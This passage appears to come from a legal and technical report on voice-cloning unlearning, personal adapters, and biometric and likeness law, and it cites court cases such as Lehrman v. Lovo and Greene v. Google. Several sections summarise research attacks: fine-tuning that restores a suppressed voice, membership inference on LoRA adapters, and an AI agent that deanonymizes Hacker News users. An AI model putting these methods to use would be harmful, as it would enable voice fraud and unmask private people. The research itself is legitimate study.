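*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of recognition with a simple filter. The filter compared each clip with recordings of one blocked speaker and replaced the clip with someone else's if the similarity exceeded 0.86, the encoder's default threshold. It blocked the right person, but it also replaced so many other people's clips that similarity was equally low, at 0.63, for the blocked speaker and everyone else. When the researchers gave the filter each speaker's identity, similarity for other speakers stayed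 at 0.87. A better threshold would surely help, but a longer list of blocked people makes false matches more likely.

PatientDesk AI's identity check wrongly accepted 0.45% of pairs of different speakers. If a service used a check with that error rate to compare each new customer with N blocked people, the chance of at least one false match would be roughly

1 − (1 − 0.0045)ᴺ

The estimated chance of a false match is 36% for a list of 100 people and 99% for a list of 1,000. The estimate treats the comparisons as independent, though they are not fully independent. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more blocked speakers. Even so, a large service could not use a blocklist like this without turning away many innocent customers, who might include a patient who sounds like Nora and wants to preserve her own voice.

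TGU seems better at telling similar voices apart. Kim and colleagues selected clips of other people whose voices scored above 0.40 for similarity to a forgotten speaker. The unlearned model still copied these people's voices almost as well as before, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637 before unlearning.

### Handling one request after another

TruS can start blocking a new person at once. TGU needs more training, which took 430 hours on two graphics processors in Lee and colleagues' experiment with ten speakers. Requests also arrive at different times, and in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that using TGU to suppress a second speaker weakened its suppression of the first. The first speaker's similarity score was 0.164 after TGU suppressed her voice, but rose back to 0.612 after they applied it to the second speaker. The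 second round included ordinary training on other voices, which restored the model's general ability to copy, but no training to keep suppressing the first speaker.

The developer could repeat TGU for everyone who had ever asked to be forgotten, but it would then have to keep their recordings. Kim, Kang and colleagues call this the "data retention paradox". The training would also take longer with each new request. At the third request, training on all three speakers took 87.5 hours, compared with 29 for the newest speaker alone.

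The paper's own method, CORTIS, restricts each new round of training to the parameters that matter most for the new speaker. It also blocks changes in the directions that earlier rounds used to suppress other people's voices. After five requests, all five speakers scored below 0.18, and a later request took 3.5 hours. But the model's score for copying everyone else fell from 0.649 to 0.527, a drop of nearly a fifth. A service with thousands of requests would need a much better result.

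Suppressing many speakers at once is also difficult. Lertpetchpun and colleagues worked with StyleTTS2, another open model. They measured how often a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker was closer to its clip than a randomly chosen output for a forgotten speaker was to its own. A perfect method would score 1, and one that made no difference would score about 0.5. Their best results were 0.95 for one forgotten speaker, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. Kim and colleagues had found almost no decline between one speaker and ten, but ten may be too few for the problem to appear.

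### Getting a forgotten voice back

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without TruS, because the protection is a separate step in the software. TGU changes the weights, so an attacker must do more work. But if the developer has already released the original model, anyone with a copy can keep using it.

Kim and colleagues tested whether further training could undo TGU. With 15 minutes of audio from each forgotten speaker, similarity rose to 0.735, higher than in the original model. They don't regard this as recovery, because the model became bad at copying everyone else, and an attacker with that much audio could train a different speech model anyway. Both points are true, but neither protects Nora from an attacker who wants only her voice and can get the audio from her podcast.

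With one minute of audio per speaker, the attack failed and similarity stayed at 0.162. This is more encouraging, since many fraudsters would have only a short recording. However, the attack's training damaged the model's ability to copy anyone, which suggests the attack was crude. A more careful attacker could freeze the model and train a small adapter, or include other speakers' recordings to preserve the model's general ability. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test attacks on CORTIS. *ROVER*, a paper on removing several identities from generative models, reports that existing methods can weaken or fail under malicious attack.

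### Whether suppression counts as erasure

Erasure under the GDPR concerns data, and none of these methods is designed to remove the trace that Nora's podcast left in a speech model. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026), Ok, Han and colleagues attempted this for speech recognition. They trained a recogniser on 100 speakers and then tried to remove five. They measured success by membership inference, which tries to detect whether a speaker was in the training data. Its accuracy on the five speakers fell from 60.1% to 52.6%, almost the same as for a model that had never trained on them. The recogniser could still transcribe their speech, though its word error rate rose from 8.9% to 9.6%. This is much closer to what Article 17 requires, but a voice-cloning model treated the same way could presumably still imitate all five.

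Suppression can add information about a person. If Nora's voice was never in the training data, the base model contains nothing specific to her. TGU then trains it on her recordings until it treats her voice differently from similar ones. Someone with the resulting model could give it an unknown speaker's clip and check whether the output copied the voice. If it didn't, the speaker would probably be someone the model was trained not to copy, and if Nora were the only such person, this would identify her. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but a court could find on this basis that the unlearned weights contain a voiceprint even if the original weights did not. CORTIS avoids keeping recordings, but it keeps records of how the model's parameters responded to each forgotten speaker, and these are arguably personal data too.

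The problem is plainer with a blocklist, because a company that stores Nora's embedding to recognise and refuse her voice is using it to identify her. The embedding would therefore be a voiceprint under even the narrowest reading of BIPA. Nora could sign a written release when she asks for the block. But BIPA also requires the embedding to be destroyed within three years of her last interaction with the company, so her protection would lapse unless she kept in touch. A leak would also be serious, because some speech models can use an embedding to imitate a voice, and the list would contain embeddings of the people who most wanted to avoid cloning.

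The best argument for suppression is that it addresses Nora's main worry. Someone could call her mother in her voice tomorrow, whereas a faint trace of an old podcast in a model's weights may never affect her. Retraining without the ten speakers lowered their speaker similarity by 0.021, while TGU lowered it by 0.539. If the developer can show that its base model holds nothing identifiable about her, Article 17 gives her no claim against the model, and of these measures only a block would help her.

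This is a good reason to offer people a block, but a block should not replace deletion. Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request under the GDPR might have nothing to do with suppressing a model's outputs. Nora may want her recordings deleted and also object to the company keeping a new measurement of her voice. The company should therefore delete what it holds and ask separately whether she wants a block, explaining what it would need to keep and that the block covers only its own service.

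A service could avoid keeping a blocklist by cloning only voices whose owners have confirmed their consent. PatientDesk AI's check on its fine-tuned voices works this way, with separate consent to the voice comparison. People who never use the service therefore don't have to give it a voice sample to be protected. But the company doesn't apply this check to its instant clones. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the only safeguard for those is the user's own statement that the speaker has consented.

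## Models trained on how a person writes, types or chooses

A company can build a model of Nora without recording her, by training an adapter on her emails, measuring the rhythm of her typing, or predicting what she would decide from her past decisions at work. A text adapter works the same way as a speech adapter, but the law treats them differently. BIPA does not cover behavioural data, while the GDPR and California's privacy act treat some of it as biometric.

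### One adapter for each user

By 2021, researchers were training a small component for each user of a shared text model. UserAdapter used one trained vector per user and kept the model frozen, according to *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025). In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Tan, Zeng and colleagues gave each user a LoRA adapter instead. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on each of seven tasks using other people's data. For each task, they then trained separate adapters for the 100 people with the longest histories.

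| Task | Past items per user (average) | General model | With the user's adapter | With four past items in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the paper a researcher cited (accuracy) | 318 | 65.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Sorting news articles (accuracy) | 220 | 78.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 56 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 960 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
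| Writing headlines (overlap with the user's words) | 270 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.198 |
| Writing titles for academic papers (overlap) | 443 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.499 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (overlap) | 121 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.562 |

The adapters improved on the general model in every task. But in five of the seven, putting four of the user's past items into the prompt worked better than the adapter alone. Combining the two beat either one alone in every task except rating prediction.

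Adapters were most useful when a person's history had little to do with the question. Tan and colleagues repeated the citation task using only each user's 100 least relevant items. Accuracy with one past item in the prompt fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while accuracy with the adapter stayed at 68.3%.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of such an adapter is specific to one person. In a comparison of adapters trained separately for different people, 32 common directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions accounted for less than 1%. The paper's system, LINEUP, trains a bank of components that everyone shares, uses a person's history to choose among them, and fits only eight numbers to that person. A private adapter in the same tests had 4.19 million parameters. LINEUP tagged 64.5% of films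 correctly, compared with 61.9% for the private adapters, and scored 63.4% without the eight numbers.

Erasing Nora's eight numbers but keeping her history would change very little, because a service like LINEUP gets most of its personalisation from the history. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a method that generates an adapter from a user's profile in one step, with no training for that user. A company could delete such an adapter and generate it again at any time. The method tagged only 52.1% of films correctly in Sui and colleagues' tests, so for now it loses much of the benefit.

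*Panza* (2024), a writing assistant that runs on the user's own computer, is the closest published system to an adapter trained on Nora's emails. It needs several hundred or a few thousand of the user's sent emails. A general model first rewrites each email as a short instruction, such as a request to set up a Wednesday meeting with Joanne. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to turn each instruction back into the original email.

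There is little public evidence that commercial text services store separate weights for each customer. *TwinVoice* (2025) mentions SecondMe, an industry system for "lifelong personal modeling", but that description fits stored notes as well as trained weights.

### Imitations that use text instead of weights

Many simulations of named people don't involve training. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) simulated a member of their own team using a language model that received instructions and searched ten years of that person's messages for relevant passages. Twenty of the person's friends and colleagues then chatted by text with two anonymous partners and had to pick the real person.

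In 20 rounds, the judges chose between the real team member and the model, and picked the person 13 times. In another ten rounds, they chose between a friend and the model, both pretending to be the team member, and picked the model seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The model may be about as convincing as the person, but 20 rounds are too few to tell.

Wellyanto and colleagues also review earlier simulations. One put two hours of interview transcripts into a model's prompt, and another used answers to a 500-question survey. Two projects compared prompting with fine-tuning on a person's messages. Fine-tuning worked better in the first. In the second, it captured everyday chat style better, but searching the messages worked better for opinions and preferences. The second project's imitations were also far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances.

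Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a model of one individual either. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) distinguishes models trained on the answers of large groups of people from digital twins, which start from one person's answers. Such twins can be quite inaccurate. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of twins built from more than 500 answers per person, in which the twins' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's.

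If a company gives a model Nora's messages without training on them, there are no per-person weights to classify. The company still holds the messages, which are personal data in Europe regardless of which software processes them.

### How the three laws define behaviour

BIPA's closed list of identifiers includes no form of behaviour, unless a voice counts as one. The definitions, in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, also state that biometric identifiers "do not include writing samples", and they exclude information derived from those samples. The phrase appears next to "written signatures", so the legislature may have been thinking only of handwriting. That reading hardly helps the argument that BIPA covers an email style, because style isn't on the list.

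The GDPR's definition of biometric data covers "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and the same conditions apply to behaviour as to a voice.

California's definition uses similar words but, unlike the GDPR's, includes the purpose of establishing identity. It covers "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics", including "keystroke patterns or rhythms" and "gait patterns or rhythms", according to *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), as published by AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The law firm BCLP notes that Nevada's consumer health data law also covers gait and keystroke patterns.

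### Three models of Nora

Three models of the same person show the differences. A software company trains an adapter on Nora's emails to draft her replies. A website measures her typing to check that she is the person logging in. An insurer where she spent 12 years approving and rejecting claims trains an adapter on her decisions so that, after she leaves, staff can use it to predict what she would have done.

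| | BIPA | GDPR | California's privacy act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email adapter | Outside | Personal data; not special category data merely because of her style | Personal information; not biometric |
| Typing model for login | Outside | Biometric and special category data | Biometric and sensitive information |
| Insurer's model of her decisions | Outside | Personal data | Personal information; not biometric |

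Nora's email adapter is personal data for much the same reason as her voice model, since the EDPB's reasoning is not limited to voices. Her way of writing could count as a behavioural characteristic, but the company uses the adapter to write, not to identify her, so Article 9's rule on biometric data probably doesn't apply. Article 9 could still apply because of what the emails reveal, such as an illness. If Nora trains the adapter herself, at home and on her private mail, the GDPR's household exemption covers her.

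California treats the contents of a person's emails as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. The software company would therefore handle sensitive information when it trained the adapter, even though Nora's style is not biometric.

Unlike a voice recording of Nora alone, her emails also contain information about other people, and she can't consent on their behalf. Wellyanto and colleagues observe that commercial assistants now connect to personal message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed to it.

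The typing model is the clearest biometric system of the three because it is the only one that exists to identify a person. The website's software times how long the person holds each key and pauses between keys, then compares the pattern with a stored one. Under European law, its purpose counts as identification, as Spain's data protection authority found for Yoti's face checks, so the company would usually need the person's explicit consent. California law expressly lists this kind of data, but BIPA doesn't cover it.

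But the result depends on how the website uses the data. If it measured her typing only to improve spelling correction, the data would no longer meet California's definition of biometric information, and Article 9 would not apply to them as biometric data.

The insurer's model is personal data as long as people can connect it with Nora. Taking her name off the file would make little difference if her colleagues know whose judgment the model imitates. In Europe the insurer would need a legal basis for keeping it. Her employment contract has ended, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent, so the insurer would probably rely on legitimate interest. It has good reasons to keep its claim files but weaker ones to keep a simulation of one former employee, particularly if it could train a model on all its staff instead. Nora could object, and she might also complain about accuracy,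 since the model could approve a claim that she would have rejected and staff would attribute the mistake to her.

California's definition of personal information fits this model well. It includes "professional or employment-related information" and inferences a business uses to profile someone's preferences, abilities and aptitudes. Nora can ask to see such inferences even if the insurer generated them internally, unless the insurer can show that an exception applies. California's privacy act covers a business's employees as well as its customers.

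A model trained on the combined decisions of 300 claims handlers might be neither biometric nor personal data. It would have to predict what the insurer usually decides, without letting anyone recover information about a particular handler. Under the EDPB's test, the insurer would have to show that this protection covers every handler.

### Whether an adapter can identify a writer

None of these laws treats the email adapter as biometric when a company uses it only to write. The argument for changing that starts from the premise that a model that can reproduce a person's style may also recognise it, much as a voice adapter might recognise a speaker. Researchers have tested this idea on text.

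Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained separate small models on the books of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They held back one book by each author and measured how well every model predicted it. The measure is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, every book had its lowest loss under its own author's model. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth book in the *Oz* series to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars now do, and not to L. Frank Baum, the original author of the series.

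This result is impressive, but the conditions were easy. Each model learned from 643,041 tokens, or very roughly 480,000 words. A thousand emails of 100 words each would supply about a fifth of that. The models were also small and trained from scratch, whereas an adapter is added to a base model that already predicts most people's writing well. Finally, the test had only eight candidate authors, and choosing the one with the lowest loss would still produce a match if the real author were not among them.

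Results with more people are mixed. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) describes a similar method that outperformed earlier ones on a dataset of 50 bloggers. On a news dataset, the method did worse than an older technique that counts short sequences.

Comparing an imitation with real writing seems much less reliable. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used an authorship model that scores how similar two sets of texts are. When each set held five real blog posts, two sets by the same person scored higher than two sets by different people 96% of the time. Sawant then asked a language model to imitate 50 bloggers, using sample posts or descriptions of their style but no training. The imitations scored at most 0.508 for similarity to the intended blogger, while real posts by two unrelated bloggers averaged 0.626. Under every method, the language model's own style was stronger in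 the text than the blogger's.

Sawant expects that closing the gap would require fine-tuning but did not test this. A trained adapter may therefore be a better identifier than a prompt, but these results don't establish that. The similarities Sui and colleagues found between users' adapters also suggest that much of what an adapter learns is not distinctive. Size is a poor guide to how well an adapter identifies someone. LINEUP's eight numbers take up 128 bits, enough to give everyone on Earth a different code, but Sui and colleagues did not test whether someone could work out the right code from a new piece of writing.

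An adapter can also reveal which text it was trained on. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen membership inference attacks on language models with LoRA adapters and found that access to the public base model makes the attacks more effective, because an attacker can measure how much better the adapter makes the model at predicting a particular email. Of the four defences tested, only two reduced the risk without making the model less useful: randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and leaving some layers unadapted.

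*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that attackers can reconstruct training text far more easily from a separate adapter than from a model whose weights have all changed, because the adapter isolates what the model learned. This risk seems particularly serious for a system like Panza, which is trained to reproduce the user's actual emails.

A personalized assistant can expose private information about its user even without per-person weights. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied assistants that keep a compressed description of each user. Their attack recovered private information about the user from the assistant's choices in response to a series of carefully chosen questions, without access to the stored description.

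Facts recovered in this way can identify someone more easily than style can. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts with names, profile links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users, at a cost of $1 to $4 each, but misidentified 25. These users were easier targets than most because they had all publicly linked their accounts to their real profiles. The agent relied heavily on jobs, interests and other details that people had mentioned. Other tools also measure style, including the agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026).

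The evidence that a personal adapter is personal data is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is biometric data. If an attacker extracts an email from Nora's adapter, and the email mentions her employer and her daughter's school, those details identify her, but they are not characteristics of her behaviour.

### How much personalisation would become biometric

If style counted as biometric because it could identify someone, the law would also cover much ordinary software. A phone keyboard learns which words its owner tends to use. A mail service stores years of each customer's writing, which an authorship model could turn into a profile. Even a list of films might qualify, since Lermen and colleagues mention earlier research that used a handful of preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles. If BIPA covered all of these, a mail service with a million users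 in Illinois could owe them $1 billion for one negligent violation per user.

Style is also less fixed than a fingerprint. Nora writes differently to her manager than to her sister, and she can change her habits if she has to. Illinois lawmakers were worried about measurements that a person cannot replace.

This objection is convincing against a test based only on what data could reveal, but much weaker against one based on how the data is used, because a keyboard that suggests Nora's favourite words isn't used to identify her. Purpose requirements in Europe and California already exclude most personalisation of this kind from their biometric rules. Someone who thinks those laws go too far would also have to object to their covering the typing model, which is hard to distinguish from a fingerprint check.

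A test based on use would still cover the most worrying use of a style model, which is identifying an anonymous writer. The insurer might receive an anonymous complaint about its managers and run the text through adapters trained on its employees' emails to see which one predicts it best. In California, the adapters would arguably become biometric information at that point, since the insurer would be using behavioural characteristics to establish who wrote the complaint. In Europe, Article 9 would apply if the adapters were reliable enough to allow unique identification, so an insurer could defend itself by arguing that its method was too inaccurate to count. An employee it had wrongly accused could still rely on the GDPR's ordinary rules, because even a mistaken guess about who wrote the complaint is personal data. In Illinois, BIPA would not apply however accurate the method was.

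## Laws that protect the sound of a voice

Likeness laws depend on what other people hear, whereas biometric and data protection laws depend on the data a company holds about someone. If a furniture shop runs an advertisement in a voice that Nora's friends take for hers, she may have a claim under likeness laws whether the shop used an adapter, a short clip or an impressionist.

The leading American case, Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988), involved a human imitator. Ford had permission to use a song that Bette Midler had recorded, but not her voice, so its advertising agency hired another singer and told her to sound as much like the record as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that Midler could sue because the advertisers had deliberately imitated a well-known singer's voice to sell cars, even though they had not measured anyone's voice.

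Some states' likeness statutes also protect people who aren't famous. BIPA and New York's Civil Rights Law illustrate the difference between biometric privacy claims and likeness claims.

| | BIPA | New York Civil Rights Law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a claim | Collecting, keeping or sharing a voiceprint in breach of the act's rules | Using someone's recognisable voice without written consent |
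| Who can claim | Anyone whose voiceprint the company handled unlawfully | Any living person whose voice it is; a separate section covers some of the dead |
| Whether the use must be commercial | No | Yes, for advertising or trade |
| What a court can award | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, and an injunction | An injunction and compensation for harm, with extra damages for knowing use |

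A company that secretly stores Nora's voiceprint but never generates speech may owe her money in Illinois and nothing in New York. Where courts follow Midler, an advertiser that hires an impressionist to copy a famous voice may owe that voice's owner money even if it never stored a voiceprint.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman are voice actors in New York who took jobs through Fiverr, a website for freelance work. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" paid Sage $400 to record what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements, and told her that nobody outside would hear them. In May 2020 another anonymous user hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for anything else, then delivered the recordings for $1,200.

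Both customers allegedly worked for Lovo, which sold synthetic voice-overs by subscription. According to their account in *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the actors were later listening to a podcast called *Deadline Strike Talk* when they heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. The narrator was "Kyle Snow", a voice that Lovo offered its subscribers, apparently as the default. They also allege that Lovo was selling a clone of Sage as "Sally Coleman", and had played her real recording beside the clone in a pitch to investors.

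When the actors' lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, with permission. It added that sales were negligible and it had removed the voices. The actors say the voices stayed available. They sued in May 2024, for themselves and for other voice actors whose voices Lovo had used.

Lovo's reply made the case much simpler than the Illinois training suits, because nobody had to work out whose recordings the company had used. In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss, assuming the actors' allegations were true.

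| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Goes ahead | Selling a clone can be a use of the person's voice, even under another name |
| New York consumer law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised customers commercial rights it allegedly did not have |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The Fiverr messages could be a written agreement that limited the use |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors sell their voices as a service and had not shown that they work as a brand |
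| Copyright, for speech made by the clones | Dismissed | Imitating a recording does not infringe copyright in it |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | Too little detail about Lovo's technology |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's real recording | Goes ahead | Lovo used the recording itself |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed | They mostly repeated the contract claim or overlapped with the Civil Rights Law |

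Oetken rejected Lovo's main defence to the Civil Rights Law claim, which was that the statute doesn't cover clones of living people. Lovo argued that because New York had added a section on digital replicas of the dead, the legislature must have meant to leave the living out. But New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as someone's portrait, so Oetken reasoned that the legislature had no need to mention the living. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait".

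People have one year to sue under the Civil Rights Law, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had been publishing the cloned voices for longer than that. Oetken thought that the one-year period could restart because a voice model keeps producing new speech, but he left the question open until the parties had gathered evidence. If the period does restart, people whose clones have been on sale for years might still be able to sue.

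He also observed that Lovo's customers could be liable for using the voices. A business that rents a synthetic voice therefore can't safely rely on the provider's assurance of full commercial rights.

The actors may never find out whether they would have won. They revised their claim about training, and Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss it. Then, on May 27, 2026, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026)), in which a trustee sells a company's property to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the suit the next day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), the company listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. The liabilities evidently include little or nothing for the actors' claims, and the assets would provide little per person if divided among a large class. If Lovo still has its voice models,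 the trustee may be able to sell them. A buyer would need the actors' written consent to use their voices commercially in New York, but the Civil Rights Law doesn't clearly require anyone to delete the files.

The audiobook narrators' suit against ElevenLabs also ended without a decision. Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024) reports the narrators' allegation that "Bella" and "Adam", two voices that ElevenLabs' customers could use for free, were clones of their own. The parties settled after mediation in August 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025) calls this the first settlement in 48 copyright suits against AI companies. Under the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again, and each side pays its own costs.

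### Greene v. Google and the problem of resemblance

Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. In January 2026 David Greene, a former host of the NPR radio programme *Morning Edition*, sued Google in a California state court, claiming that the male host imitates him. In his complaint, Greene quotes a reviewer who thought the host sounded "eerily like" him, and says that other journalists and users noticed the same thing. Google's spokesperson replied that the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Because Google denies copying him, whereas Lovo admitted where its voices came from, Greene has to argue largely from how similar the voices are.

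Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was complaining about copied recordings, which would make it a copyright case. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in July. He reasoned in the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Greene objects to what NotebookLM produces, and that copyright does not cover a voice. He wrote that Greene's claims are "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice ..."

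Breyer's reasoning is less helpful to the people in Illinois who are suing over training, because they do object to what companies did with their recordings. He noted that copyright law would override Greene's unfair competition claim if that claim rested on the copying itself.

*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October. A demurrer is a request to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a valid claim. The ruling lets Greene continue his case, but it does not establish that the voice is his or that Google imitated him.

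Greene's technical evidence comes from a voice-recognition company that compared the host with recordings of his programmes. It reported a "confidence rating" of 53% to 60% on a scale from −100% to 100%, so the figure is probably a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.60 rather than a probability. The company regards anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also compared the host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity, which makes it less likely that the software was only detecting a public-radio style.

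That comparison doesn't show how many other people would score as high as Greene. If the voice-recognition company's software made false matches as often as PatientDesk AI's identity check does, a search through 2,000 male presenters and voice actors would produce about nine false matches. The voice-recognition company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice. Even a perfect score could not establish that, because an actor who naturally sounds like Greene would produce the same result.

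Listeners' reactions have a similar weakness, because Barrington and colleagues found that people sometimes mistake one similar-sounding stranger for another. Millions of people have used NotebookLM, so the host would remind some of them of a familiar presenter no matter who had recorded the voice. A survey would be more informative if it played the host and several other male voices to people who know Greene's programmes, without naming him. If many people named Greene when they heard the host and hardly anyone did for the other voices, the resemblance would be hard to dismiss.

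But resemblance alone should not be enough. Midler concerned deliberate imitation, and the court in that case read California's likeness statute as covering a person's actual voice but not another singer's imitation of it. Greene's claim under that statute therefore probably depends on Google having used his recordings. His common-law claim could succeed without them, even if Google did hire an actor, because Midler's imitator was also a paid professional. That claim would depend on whether Google chose or directed the actor to sound like Greene. Casting notes, instructions to the actor and the original studio recordings would be much better evidence of this than another similarity score. If they show that the actor was speaking in his normal voice and nobody had Greene in mind, Google should win even if many listeners mistake the voice for Greene's.

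### Statutes written for replicas

Tennessee was the first US state to rewrite its likeness law to address AI voices. Its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) took effect on July 1, 2024. It protects any individual's voice, real or simulated, as long as people can readily identify whose it is. Publishing the voice can be unlawful even outside advertising if the publisher knows that the person has not authorised it. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract.

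The act also makes anyone who offers software or a service liable if its primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without authorisation. This provision comes closer to regulating per-person weights than anything in New York's law. If a man trains an adapter on Nora's podcast and posts it online, the file has hardly any purpose other than producing her voice, and she would not have to wait for someone to publish speech made with it before suing. The developer of the base model has a much better defence, since people can use the model to produce voices with permission.

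The federal NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. It covers highly realistic computer-generated replicas of anyone's voice or appearance. It would make people liable for publishing unauthorised replicas, and companies liable for products or services designed primarily to replicate a specifically identified person without permission. Online platforms would have to remove replicas after receiving a valid notice.

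The bill would also let an adult license a digital replica for at most ten years, and only in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. An actor who agreed at 25 to let a studio use her voice forever could decide again at 35. BIPA has no such time limit.

Denmark's government proposed putting the right in copyright law instead. Under its July 2025 draft, nobody could make a realistic digital imitation of another person's voice or appearance available to the public without consent. The protection would cover everyone, not only performers, and last 50 years after death. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. The draft concerns sharing imitations with the public, so a company could train and keep a model of Nora without infringing this right.

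### The Beijing ruling and European labels

A Chinese court has already decided a dispute much like Lehrman. A voice artist surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave the recordings to a software company, which used one of them to make a text-to-speech voice. Yin found out when works she had never recorded began to circulate online in her voice.

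In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Yin's rights extended to the synthetic voice because listeners could connect it with her by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice by reference to the rules on portraits. The media company's copyright did not include permission to make an AI version of her voice, so the court ordered the media company and the software company to apologise and pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. It did not order the businesses that had only resold or used the product to pay, because they were not at fault. This was more lenient than Oetken, who thought that Lovo's customers could be liable too.

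The court's test required only that people familiar with Yin's work could recognise her, so she did not need to be widely known. An ordinary person like Nora might meet such a test by showing that her colleagues recognised her, but would find it harder to prove that strangers had.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to create a deepfake, including a realistic imitation of a real person's voice, must disclose that the audio is artificial. These duties began on 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

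A label helps listeners more than it helps Nora. Article 50 doesn't require a company to get her permission, and a company can comply fully while selling advertisements in her voice. To stop the company, she would have to rely on the GDPR or her own country's personality rights. Article 50 also doesn't require a company to label an adapter, since the duty applies to the audio the adapter produces.

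### When the model never speaks in public

Likeness laws help a person only when someone uses her voice or offers the means of producing it. Suppose a company trains an adapter on Nora's recordings and keeps it after she closes her account. Nobody has heard the clone, so nobody can recognise her voice in it. The same is true of her recordings and her embedding while they stay on the company's servers.

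| | New York | Tennessee | NO FAKES bill | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement in her cloned voice | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Her adapter, posted for anyone to download | Arguable if someone sells it | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not until someone shares the speech |
| Her adapter, stored and never used | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
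| A base model that can clone anyone from a clip | Not covered by itself | Probably not | Probably not | Not covered |

The table assumes that Nora has not agreed to any of these uses. It also shows why BIPA and the GDPR still matter to someone with a strong likeness claim. They can apply while the adapter is stored on a server, before anyone uses it to generate speech after a leak or change of ownership. Likeness law can sometimes apply to the file afterwards. Tennessee courts, for instance, can order the destruction of unlawful material and of the articles used to reproduce it. The provision lists items such as moulds, master tapes and film negatives, but an adapter performs much the same function.

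Musicians are testing whether such claims can apply to a base model. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, Isbell and several other musicians have brought a proposed class action in Massachusetts, accusing Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes. Their likely difficulty is that a likeness claim normally requires a recognisable person. A song that sounds like Isbell might meet that requirement, but a model's general ability to sing probably would not.

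### Parody, news and chance resemblance

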